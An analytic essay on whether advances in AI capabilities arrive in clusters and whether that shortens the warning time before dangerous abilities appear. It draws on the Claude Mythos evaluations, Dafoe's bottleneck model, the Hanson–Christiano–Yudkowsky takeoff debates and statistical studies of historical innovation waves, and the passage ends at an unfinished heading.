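# Do advances in AI capabilities arrive in clusters, and does that shorten warning time?

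## What clustering and warning time mean

AI models gain new abilities every few months, and some of these worry the people who build and regulate the models, including breaking into computers, helping to make biological weapons, and doing AI research without human help. Each needs its own tests and safeguards, which take time to prepare. If a model gains one worrying ability, should people expect others at about the same time, and how long would they have to act? In *AI Governance*, an early research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) framed the first question as whether capabilities would come in sequence or “many-at-once”. Developers now face that question with each large release.

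Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at hacking. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, Anthropic described a “striking leap” in cyber skills and reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. But Anthropic thought the model lacked the scientific judgment to help expert teams much in creating novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also judged, “with less confidence than for any prior model”, that it could not compress two years of AI research progress into one.

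By June, Anthropic called its judgment on novel weapons much less clear than before for the successor model, Mythos 5. In September it still judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel weapons threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold very high, at replacing the rare experts whose talent limits such work. These judgments therefore don't show that one ability arrived alone, since a model can improve equally fast in two fields and cross the threshold in only one.

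### Models, benchmarks and what goes into them

A model is a network of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, determine the model's output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them example by example until the network makes fewer errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

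A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one called ExploitBench. It gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in a web browser, and scores how far the model gets towards running code of its own choosing. The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date. Benchmarks stop being useful for tracking it once models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI found that models were already near the maximum on several older cyber benchmarks, which made Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look more alike than they were.

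Several factors determine how good a model becomes. Architecture is the design of the network. Most leading models use the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the most relevant parts of the input. Training data gives the model billions or trillions of examples to learn from. Computing power, or compute, limits how large a network a developer can train and on how much data. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training develops more specific skills. For example, developers might train the model further on radiology images, or automatically reward it for each correct answer in mathematics or each program that works.

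Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute spent at the time of use, when reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. This matters for clustering because a bigger pre-training run gives a model a broader base for everything, whereas the automatic rewards used in post-training work best where a computer can check the answer. One would expect those rewards to improve code and mathematics faster than, say, judgment about which experiment to run. Consistent with this, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the novel-weapons line because its open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment were weak and it had trouble sorting good hypotheses from bad. Bengio and colleagues call such uneven profiles “jagged”. In 2025, for example, the leading systems could win gold medals at the International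 Mathematical Olympiad and still miscount the objects in a picture.

### Pace, dependence, jumps and release dates

A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability, and a threshold is the level at which the capability starts to matter for a decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, defines a threshold more narrowly, as the level at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

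Capabilities cluster when they cross their thresholds closer together in time than independent arrivals at the same average rate would. Chance alone produces some close pairs. If models cross an important threshold at random every six months on average, the probability that another crossing follows within *t* months is 1 − e^(−t/6), or about 15% for a single month. If the pace doubles to one crossing every three months, that probability rises to about 28%. The people who have to respond feel more crowded, but the crossings haven't clustered, because the faster pace shortens every interval in the same proportion. With clustering, the average interval would stay at six months, but perhaps 40% of crossings would be followed by another within a month, and long quiet stretches would make up the difference.

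Capabilities can also depend on one another without arriving together. Dependence means that a model's skill at one thing helps to predict its skill at another, often because both draw on a shared input. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme to secure critical software with Mythos Preview, attributes the model's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. This implies dependence but doesn't establish whether the skills arrive together. For example, two skills might both rise with training compute, with one needing sixteen times as much as the other. If developers quadruple compute every year, the skills arrive two years apart. The dependence is perfect, but the skills don't cluster, and the easier one gives two years' notice of the harder one. They arrive together only if a developer makes the whole sixteenfold increase in a single model.

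A jump is a sudden gain in one capability, far above its own trend. To measure one, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, adapting the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model capability. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence that models also jumped at finding flaws is much weaker. Serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in usage credits for that kind of search. More searching with older models might have produced much of the same increase. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, got one minor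 flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

Release dates themselves make capabilities appear in bunches. If six skills mature inside a laboratory, one a month, and the company releases a model every half year, outsiders see all six arrive on the same day. The testing date matters as much. Some evaluators worked with an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, and others with the much stronger version that partners received in April. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, at one point reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial network. The April version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI. UK AISI also found that scores in its simulated networks kept rising with the amount of text the model could process, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (word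 fragments), so an evaluator with a smaller token budget could have dated the same capability later. This kind of bunching puts real pressure on the people who must assess a new model. More frequent testing inside the laboratory would remedy it, but would do little against capabilities that truly mature together.

So far this section has covered several skills arriving in one model, but clustering can also happen across developers, when several companies reach the same skill at about the same time. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model, also for a small set of companies. A second developer adds no new kind of threat, but it reduces how much time any one company can gain by holding its model back.

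### How much time a warning leaves

Warning time is the period between the first credible sign that a capability is coming and the date it can be used. The sign might be a partial score on a hard benchmark, a trial in which novices do better with a model's help, or a well-founded forecast. How credible it has to be is a matter of judgment. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an “evidence dilemma” because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves society exposed.

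The end point of warning time is no easier to fix. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the demonstration of a capability from its deployment and its effects on society, and recommends that security policy follow mainly the demonstration. When warning time ends depends on whose use of the capability one fears. Anthropic's staff could widely use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to rule out damage to the company's own infrastructure. The public heard of the model six weeks later, on 7 April. A criminal group would have to wait for a comparable model with weaker restrictions.

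Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* focuses on that last wait, the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, and calls it an “adaptation buffer”. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delay wide access, or forecast the capability sooner. But Toner doubts that the buffer would suffice if several new misuse threats, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, arrived within a few years.

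Response lead time is the time between deciding on a response and the response taking effect. It can be long for software repairs. According to an article in Lawfare, developers have to test each patch for conflicts, and the administrators who install it must test it again while keeping their own services running; a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and that they may not speed up as AI progress does. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said that securing the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months.

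A simple sum connects these quantities:

time to spare = warning time − delay before testing detects the capability − response lead time

In a hypothetical case, early results contain a credible sign that models will be able to attack a certain kind of industrial controller, and on the current trend criminals could have such a model in 14 months. Evaluators test every three months, so at worst they notice the sign three months late. Manufacturers then need eight months to repair the controllers, which leaves three months to spare. If the capability instead arrives seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's central estimate, the repairs finish four months after criminals could have the model.

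| Case (months) | Warning time | Detection delay | Response lead time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capability, on trend | 14 | 3 | 8 | +3 |
| One capability, seven months early | 7 | 3 | 8 | −4 |
| Two capabilities together, one response team | 14 | 3 | 16 for the later response | −5 |

The bottom row shows the effect of clustering. Each capability gives the full 14 months of warning, but one team has to deal with both and can't start on the second until it has finished the first, so the second response is five months late. With two teams, or one safeguard that covers both dangers, there would again be three months to spare. Clustering can therefore reduce the time available to respond without shortening any single warning, and how much it does so depends on whether the responses need the same people.

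### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of clustering is the dates on which models cross capability thresholds. If capabilities cluster, the number of thresholds crossed per quarter should vary more than it would if crossings happened at random at a constant average rate, and the extra variation should remain after correcting for a rising pace and for release dates. Evenly spread crossings would count against clustering, as would bunches that disappear once evaluators test the versions of a model that exist between releases.

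There are few such dates, so other evidence is needed. Scores on unrelated benchmarks may rise together only because all of them improved over the same years, so a correlation that persists among models of the same age is stronger evidence. Training experiments can provide more direct evidence, because researchers can change one input and measure which skills change. If several skills start improving faster within the same few months, that points to a common cause, while a sharp improvement in a model's coding with its other skills still on trend is evidence against one. It is weaker evidence of clustering when forecasters underestimate many capabilities at once, because a panel that is too cautious about AI in general would make the same errors without any clustering.

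Whatever their method, researchers need to choose their capabilities and thresholds before they look at the dates, because these choices can affect whether they find a cluster. For example, Mythos Preview brought one advance if hacking counts as a single capability, but a small cluster if exploiting flaws is counted separately from judging how serious they are. Epoch AI found the model better than its predecessors at judging severity too.

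## How shared inputs could make capabilities arrive together

Exploiting a software flaw and judging how serious it is both depend on reading code closely, so a developer who improves how well a model reads code will probably improve both. Dafoe looked for general reasons like this why capabilities might arrive together. He put them first in the agenda because much of the rest depended on whether capabilities would arrive together. If most of the important ones arrived at once, there would be little point in studying which comes first.

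### From a common ability to a surge of money

The simplest reason is that many tasks may need the same underlying ability. Deep learning, which means training networks with many layers, brought progress in the seemingly separate problems of image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing. Dafoe thought that an advance in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another, might do the same. The extreme case is a general ability to reason. A system with only a four-year-old's general intelligence might learn new fields very quickly, because it would also have a computer's memory and speed. But Dafoe allowed that general reasoning might come in several kinds, with AI far above humans in some and below them in others. He also allowed that it might be much harder to build than a superhuman hacker, in which case superhuman hacking would arrive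 early, without the other capabilities.

Other capabilities can't be developed until a missing input is available, as powered flight couldn't be until there was a good enough internal-combustion engine. Dafoe models progress in such cases as f(X, Y, Z) = MIN(X, Y, Z), so the scarcest of the three inputs determines the result. If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, X is the bottleneck. Progress is 0, and raising X to 1 takes it straight to 1. If X and Y are both 0 and Z is 1, Z is an overhang, a stock of something useful that has no effect until the other inputs increase too.

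The formula describes one capability but extends easily to two that share inputs. Suppose coding and biology capabilities both depend on the training method and compute, while coding also depends on a stock of code and biology on a stock of biological data. The levels in this example are invented.

| | Method | Compute | Code data | Biology data | Coding skill | Biology skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
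| At the start | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| After a better method | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| After doubling compute | 8 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

With the poor method, coding and biology are both stuck at 2, however much compute and data the developer has. The better method raises both on the same day because the other inputs they needed were already available. Doubling the compute after that adds one point to coding, which then runs short of code data. It adds nothing to biology, which had already run short of biology data. A shared bottleneck produces a cluster only while it is the scarcest input for several skills at once, and the size of the joint jump depends on how much of the other inputs accumulated while the bottleneck lasted.

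Dafoe suggests several stocks that might build up: computer hardware that a better algorithm could use, powerful general algorithms that nobody has found yet, and unused text that a machine could learn from, such as digitised science textbooks. Developers have since trained language models on much of that text, so this overhang is smaller than it was in 2018.

Capabilities can also improve one another even if they share no input at the start. In Dafoe's example, a system that understands language could cheaply build large datasets from the internet. Those datasets could help machines learn how different tasks relate, which would improve transfer between tasks and, in turn, language understanding.

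When AI gets better at AI research, every other skill is affected. In a footnote, Dafoe gives the condition for an "intelligence explosion" as an autoregressive parameter that stays above 1, which means that each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Suppose the first generation of AI researchers adds 10 points to some scale of capability. If each later gain is 0.8 times the one before, ten generations add about 45 points and the total never reaches 50, so a capability 200 points away never arrives. If each gain is 1.2 times the one before, ten generations add about 260 points, and that capability arrives with the ninth.

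A surge of investment can relieve several bottlenecks at once because it pays for more compute, data and researchers, although it can't buy a method that nobody has thought of. Dafoe also notes that if training a system takes far more computation than running it, the developer can use the same machines afterwards to run thousands of copies. That adds no new capability, but it shortens the time between the first success and mass use.

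### General-purpose technologies

In *General Purpose Technologies “Engines of Growth?”* (1992, final version published 1995), the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg asked why a few technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, seem to drive whole eras of growth. A general-purpose technology is an input shared by many industries. It has a lot of room to improve, and each improvement makes those industries' own research more productive. Their advances in turn encourage further improvements to the technology. For example, better chips make new kinds of software worth writing, and that software creates demand for better chips.

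Gains may not reach every industry quickly, though. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the makers of a technology and its users deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late", because neither is paid for all the good its inventions do the other. Both can slow down further if they have trouble forecasting each other's advances. An AI company that trains a model, builds tools around it and uses both in its own research avoids much of this, unlike a chemical manufacturer that buys access to the same model. So software and AI research would probably benefit sooner than chemistry, even from a model that had improved equally in all three.

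In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg modelled the delay between a general-purpose technology's arrival and its effect on the economy. Each new technology prompts people to invest in complementary inputs. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough of these exist, and then grows faster. This delay can bunch gains as well as postpone them, because industries waiting for the same missing input can all start benefiting when it arrives. The slowdown also varies by technology. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that American productivity slowed more in the computer era than in the electricity era.

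These delays affect how people use a technology more than they affect the capabilities an evaluator would measure. A model may pass a biology test on the day its training ends, but anyone who wants to apply its answers still needs a laboratory, materials and practice.

### One common factor and many thresholds

A small model helps to put numbers on all this. Let each skill be

skill = loading × common factor + specific part

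The common factor stands for whatever lifts all the skills together, such as compute or a better training method. A skill's loading is how strongly it responds to that factor, and its specific part covers what helps it alone, such as a good collection of biological data. A capability arrives when its skill reaches its threshold, which happens when

common factor = (threshold − specific part) ÷ loading

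In the simplest case, every loading is 1, every specific part is 0 and the thresholds are 3 points apart. If the common factor rises by 6 points a year, models cross a threshold every six months. At 14 points a year, they cross one every 2.6 months. Both rates are close to those researchers have measured for leading models in recent years. A new model that is 9 points better than the last crosses three thresholds at once.

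The 9-point jump is an example of clustering, because three capabilities that would have taken a year and a half to arrive at the slower speed arrive on the same day. The higher speed alone is not. Of the mechanisms above, a shared ability or a removed bottleneck could produce the jump, while money and AI research done by AI would mostly raise the speed, at least at first.

Differences in loadings and specific parts make skills arrive at different times. A skill with a loading of 0.5 gains 4.5 points from the 9-point jump and may stay short of its threshold. A skill that starts 3 points ahead of the rest arrives six months early when the common factor rises by 6 points a year, but only 2.6 months early when it rises by 14. Faster general progress therefore brings arrival dates closer together even if the skills become no more alike.

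Capabilities could cluster without any jump in the underlying technology if their thresholds were close together. If three thresholds sat at 160, 160.5 and 161, for example, models improving smoothly by 6 points a year would cross all three within two months. Thresholds might be this close if each were near the level of a human expert and experts in different fields were about equally hard to match.

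### Less time after the first arrival, more notice of the second

Suppose two capabilities will both arrive in the next three years, and each is equally likely to arrive in any of the 12 quarters. If they are independent, the chance that they arrive in the same quarter is 1/12, or about 8%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that one input, perhaps a new training method, will produce both together. The chance that they arrive in the same quarter becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/12, or about 54%, and the average gap between them falls from four quarters to two. A government that waited to see the first capability before preparing for the second would, more often than not, have less than three months to prepare.

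But the same dependence means that the arrival of one skill helps predict when another will arrive. In the earlier example, the thresholds are 3 points apart and the common factor rises by 6 points a year. If coding comes first and hacking next, and the specific part of each skill varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, then hacking follows coding by six months on average, with a standard deviation of just under three months. The chance that hacking comes less than a month after coding, or before it, is about 4%, compared with 15% for random arrivals at the same average interval. The average warning time is the same in both cases, but it is much more reliable with dependence.

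Coding can give early notice of hacking only if the parts specific to each capability are small. When those parts vary by 4 points instead of 1, the standard deviation of the gap between the two arrivals grows to about eleven months, and hacking comes first roughly three times in ten. The common factor must also rise gradually, since a 9-point jump would bring both capabilities in the same model, without any notice. Anthropic traced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its coding and reasoning, which suggests that evaluators should watch coding scores for early signs of hacking. They would get less notice if the steps between models were larger.

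### Hanson on small innovations

In the 2018 blog post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that large steps are rare. Research finds that most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements. Hanson granted exceptions such as nuclear weapons, but saw the same pattern in computer science and in AI so far. The post was partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that discarded all human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Hanson answered that one large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquakes are distributed, but that two big AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

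Hanson also proposed a test using citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. If machine learning advanced in bigger lumps than other fields, its citations should be more unequal, and Hanson expected that they weren't. An addition to the post acknowledges that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, though Hanson thought this unlikely. The objection seems serious, however, because researchers cite the best work available whether or not it changed much. The top paper in a slow-moving field could therefore get as many citations, relative to its field's average, as the top paper in a field making large advances.

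AI progress gives less warning when it comes in large lumps than when it comes in many small advances. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, Hanson imagined that human-level AI was two centuries away on average. If it came as one lump, it would have a 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any year, including the next, so people would have to prepare at once. If it took many small advances, it might arrive within 10% of the two-century estimate, and people could see it approaching. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century off, which now looks much too long, but his reasoning about lumps doesn't depend on that number.

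Hanson told AI Impacts that big ideas usually need many small insights to make them work, and that this smooths out progress. The best locomotives, for example, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps are a small part of the total gain. A reader of the 2018 post drew the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the largest explosion anyone could produce until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Both examples fit Dafoe's MIN function. Small innovations produce smooth gains in capability only where a partly finished system is already useful. A locomotive with a mediocre boiler still runs and gets better with each repair, but a bomb doesn't go off until the last necessary part is in place.

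Hanson was mainly arguing against the idea that one team would make a large breakthrough and leave everyone else behind. In the same post, he expects rapid change spread across the world once AI can replace most human workers. So several skills could improve together at every company without contradicting his argument, which concerns the size of any one company's lead.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson notes that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that broadly improve abilities. A reader replied that the two properties probably go together, since a system able to improve itself would advance both suddenly and broadly. If one advance in ten is lumpy and one in ten is broad, then one in a hundred would be both if the properties were independent, but one in twenty would be both if half of the lumpy advances were also broad.

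A related dispute concerns how much a single system will do. In *How Lumpy AI Services*, Hanson discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI might consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms, each of which could improve on its own schedule. Critics answered that services needing similar faculties would be more efficient as one system, and that machine learning tends to work best when developers train a system on a whole task at once. Hanson compared their argument to the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms, and he expected large AI systems to need more internal structure than small ones. So far the critics have been closer to the truth about how much one system will do. The leading developers sell general models, and when a developer replaces its model, customers get the changes in coding, mathematics and biology on the same day.

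### Christiano on smooth progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended gradual progress for a different reason. The essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have changed the world a great deal. In economic terms, Christiano predicted that there will be a full four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, with Yudkowsky answering it section by section.

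Christiano's argument rests on incentives. If investors would pay some sum for an AI that could take over the world, they would have had reason to pay half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it. When many people compete to improve something, they fill in the intermediate steps, so for coding Christiano expected “crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants”. Sudden gains come mostly in things that few people have been trying to improve. Christiano suspected that the leap in Go owed a lot to the change from single programmers to a large team at the AI company DeepMind. An industry that has invested trillions would leave fewer easy gains of that kind.

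Yudkowsky thought the comparison of humans with chimpanzees was evidence against this. He argued that evolution added fairly few genes to something like a chimpanzee, and the resulting species could eventually do metallurgy and nuclear physics, though it hadn't been selected for either. A small change in design might likewise make an AI capable in many fields. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting for that sort of usefulness, and that traits nobody is optimising can change very fast, whereas AI developers will be working on usefulness all along. Hanson questioned the premise of a single change, telling AI Impacts that the research pointed to several modest improvements in the brain. Human evolution is only one case, so it can show at most that a common ability of this kind is possible. It doesn't show how soon developers might find one, or whether they would find weaker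 versions first.

Yudkowsky also argued that smooth progress in a technology need not bring smooth progress in what it can do. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons sets off the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation relative to the one before. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown more than twenty-thousandfold. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold. Christiano thought AI would speed up research gradually, perhaps doubling the pace of the whole field, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. He did allow one exception, which amounts to an overhang of unused AI. If people refused for some unrelated reason to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds,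 he thought a very sudden takeoff would be likely.

In another example, which bears more directly on clustering, Yudkowsky remarked that between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, “a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click”. However, GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, so a single release brought improvements that intermediate models would have spread over several dates. The improvement that seemed sudden to users might have looked gradual if plotted against model size.

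*Foom and Doom 1* argues that anyone who expects smooth progress must identify what limits it. If one input is a large and easy source of ability, they can say that another input is the limit, but they can't say this about every input. At least one must be scarce and slow to increase, yet still allow impressive results along the way. Compute is the obvious candidate because chip factories and data centres take years to build. It is a weaker candidate if a better method could get much more out of existing chips, which is the hardware overhang again.

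Even if Christiano is right that progress will be continuous, it could be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. At an even pace, AI would become able to do another tenth of the economy's work every four and a half months. But according to the article, later systems would do more and more of the research, so the last few tenths would come faster than the first.

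## What the history of technology shows about clusters and jumps

Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued from a few cases, such as locomotives, nuclear piles and the human brain, but a few cases can support almost any view of how progress happens. Other researchers have collected long lists of inventions and records and tested them for clusters and jumps. Most of this work predates modern AI, and some predates computers.

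### Did major innovations come in waves?

In *Business Cycles* (1939), the economist Joseph Schumpeter divided the history of industrial capitalism into waves of about fifty years. Each began with new industries that grew out of a few radical innovations, and faded as those industries ran out of room to grow. The railway wave, for example, rose from 1843 to 1869 and fell until 1897. Simon Kuznets reviewed the book in 1940 and pointed out that Schumpeter hadn't shown that radical innovations cluster in time, or explained convincingly why they should (recounted in Kleinknecht, *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, 1987).

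Gerhard Mensch tried to fill both gaps in 1975 with a list of "basic innovations", which replace a technology rather than improve it, as railways replaced horse-drawn carriages. They seemed to cluster in the worst years of depressions. Mensch argued that firms neglect new inventions while their existing products sell well, and take them up only when falling profits leave no alternative. The inventions came more evenly over time than the innovations. In Dafoe's terms, the unused inventions formed an overhang, and the bottleneck was firms' willingness to take risks.

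According to Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, Clark, Freeman and Soete objected that Mensch had based his list, somewhat arbitrarily, on a book whose authors never meant it as a representative sample. The book also dealt more with inventions than with their commercial introduction.

Kleinknecht accepted much of this criticism and built a larger sample of 311 cases from three lists, including Mensch's. Kleinknecht counted an innovation on all three lists three times, reasoning that the compilers agreed it was important. He then divided the years from 1861 to 1968 into periods that should have been strong or weak for innovation. A t-test showed that the averages for the two kinds of period differed by more than chance would explain. On one of the lists alone, the average rose from 0.86 innovations a year in 1861–1881 to 1.76 in the next twenty years, fell to 0.81 in 1901–1927, and recovered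 to 1.44 in 1927–1962. Kleinknecht found little sign of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century.

The results depend heavily on where the periods begin and end. Solomou, another economist, had run a similar comparison using Mensch's periods and found an almost perfectly random pattern in one of the same lists. Kleinknecht used periods that ran about twelve years ahead of the ups and downs of the economy, and reported that leads of ten or fifteen years gave much the same result. But any random series has busy and quiet stretches, and a researcher who looks for boundaries that match them will usually find some. Silverberg thinks this problem undermines both studies, whatever they concluded.

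### Random arrivals bunch too

The right baseline for judging whether innovations cluster is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. A quiet decade doesn't make the next year any busier. If innovations averaged two a year, a century would typically include about 14 years with none and about five years with five or more. A historian could probably find a cause for each of those years, even though they arose by chance.

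In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts, a measure of their spread, equals their mean. Six years with 2, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 4 innovations have a mean of 2 and a sample variance of 2, which is what random arrivals produce on average. Six years with 0, 0, 6, 0, 1 and 5 also have a mean of 2, but the squared distances from it add up to 38. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of years, gives a sample variance of 7.6. Statisticians call counts overdispersed when their variance exceeds what a Poisson process would produce. A Poisson process with a mean of 2 would produce six yearly counts with a variance this high less than 1% of the time.

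The t-test assumes that measurements follow a bell curve, which small counts don't, and Silverberg considers this fatal to Kleinknecht's method. Counting some innovations three times would also make even random arrivals look clustered, because it triples the mean but multiplies the variance by nine.

A rising trend can also look like clustering. If innovations average one a year for half a century and three a year for the next, the yearly counts for the whole century have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, even though arrivals within each half are random. Counts of AI capabilities have the same problem, since progress sped up in 2024. Silverberg and Lehnert found that the rate of innovation in the historical lists grew by between 0.5% and 1% a year. Once they removed that trend, the overdispersion was much smaller but still statistically significant.

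Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) ran the most careful test in *Breaking the waves*. They merged earlier lists, counted each innovation once at its earliest date, and allowed for a curved trend. They then compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the average rate itself varies at random. To illustrate the difference, a negative binomial with a mean of 2 innovations a year and a variance of 4 gives no innovations in 25% of years and six or more in 6%. A Poisson process with the same mean gives none in 14% of years and six or more in less than 2%.

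The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so major innovations did cluster. But Silverberg and Verspagen found only overdispersion, the weakest kind of clustering they had defined. The clusters did not come at regular intervals, and one busy spell did not make another more likely to follow. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that economists who attributed fifty-year waves to clusters of innovation had claimed more than the evidence supported.

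*Negative binomial regression*, a statistics tutorial, gives two reasons why counts may be overdispersed: unobserved differences in the underlying rate, and contagion, where one event makes the next more likely. Silverberg and Verspagen's tests are evidence against contagion, at least of a kind that would show up in yearly counts. That leaves a rate that rises and falls for reasons nobody has measured. Such clustering would be hard to prepare for, because a burst of innovations would come without notice and give no information about when to expect the next one.

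Other economists soon found regular cycles in the same series. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a model to the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, in which the yearly count ran from 0 to 8:

expected innovations in year *t* = exp(constant + trend × *t* + waves of several lengths)

To choose the waves, the researchers ran 66 regressions, each with a different cycle length, and kept the lengths that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. In the final model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles weren't statistically significant, with p-values of 0.112 and 0.341. The other three were, but anyone who tries 66 lengths should expect a few to fit well by chance. After a crude correction that multiplies each p-value by 66, only the 61-year cycle remains significant.

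Even that cycle is doubtful, and the evidence for random bursts is much stronger than the evidence for regular cycles. The series is long enough for only three and a half repetitions, and what looks like a slow wave could be a curved trend, which Silverberg and Verspagen allowed for and de Groot and Franses did not. De Groot and Franses also used a plain Poisson model, which makes p-values too small when counts vary more than the model assumes. The low points of their combined cycle fell in economic slumps until about 1850, but from 1883 its high points did. They also noted that the cycle lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers (5, 13, 21, 34, 55), which they could not explain.

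### A swarm is different from a coincidence

Silverberg argues that this whole literature tested a claim Schumpeter never made. Schumpeter thought that one radical innovation could set off a swarm of imitations, improvements and related innovations. The statisticians tested whether unrelated radical innovations, such as a new fibre and a new engine, tend to appear at about the same time. Either could be true without the other. For example, the car led to motels, fast food, shopping centres and suburban housing regardless of what chemists were inventing at the time.

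AI progress looks much more like a swarm of related innovations than a series of unrelated ones. Coding, hacking and theorem-proving draw on the same models, chips and training methods, so one improvement can reach all of them, as with other general-purpose technologies. A specialised biology model that a separate team trains on its own data is closer to an unrelated innovation, but most of the abilities that worry governments are now appearing in general models. The weak clustering that Silverberg and Verspagen found among major innovations is therefore poor evidence for or against clustering in AI. It would be more relevant if AI capabilities depended on breakthroughs in separate fields.

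A better historical comparison is what the economist Carlota Perez calls a technological system, a group of related innovations that develop together. Silverberg's examples are the electrical innovations of the 1870s to 1900 and the electronic ones of the late 1930s to the 1970s, from valves to transistors and integrated circuits. Each of these clusters took about thirty years or more to develop, so someone who saw the first electric motor had decades to think about what else electricity might do. A shared technology therefore doesn't guarantee that related innovations arrive at the same time, and the case for AI clusters needs a faster mechanism than the one that linked electrical inventions.

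Silverberg has also proposed a model of how swarms form, based on percolation theory, the study of how paths open up through a random grid. Each square is a possible technology, and inventors can use it only if a chain of working technologies connects it to what they already have. Opening a square may add just that square, or it may connect a whole region that was out of reach. In the model, innovations therefore cluster both in time and in neighbouring parts of the grid, and the clustering is stronger when only more radical innovations are counted. The model produces Dafoe's bottleneck without assuming anything special about the key innovation, since most squares look alike until someone opens them.

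Some evidence suggests that groups of scientific fields advance together. The psychologist Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, describes a 1975 analysis of 12,761 major scientific contributions between 800 BC and 1900. Simonton counted contributions to nine fields in periods of 25 to 100 years and removed the long-run trends. The fields that still rose and fell together formed three groups: physics, chemistry and biology; astronomy and mathematics; and technology, geography and geology. Medicine had ties to the first two groups.

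Without removing the trends, any two fields that grew between antiquity and 1900 would seem related. With the trends removed, the sciences clustered by family, and no single factor lifted all of them at once. If AI resembles this, advances in mathematics and coding might arrive close together while advances in laboratory biology follow a separate timeline. However, in Simonton's longest periods, two sciences that peaked seventy years apart could count as simultaneous.

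Another Simonton study, from 1976, looked at Europe in 25-year generations and found that activity in medicine, geology and chemistry tended to come before activity in biology. Silverberg and Verspagen found no such knock-on effects, but they had pooled all innovations into one series, which would make any influence of chemistry on biology hard to see.

### Several people, one discovery

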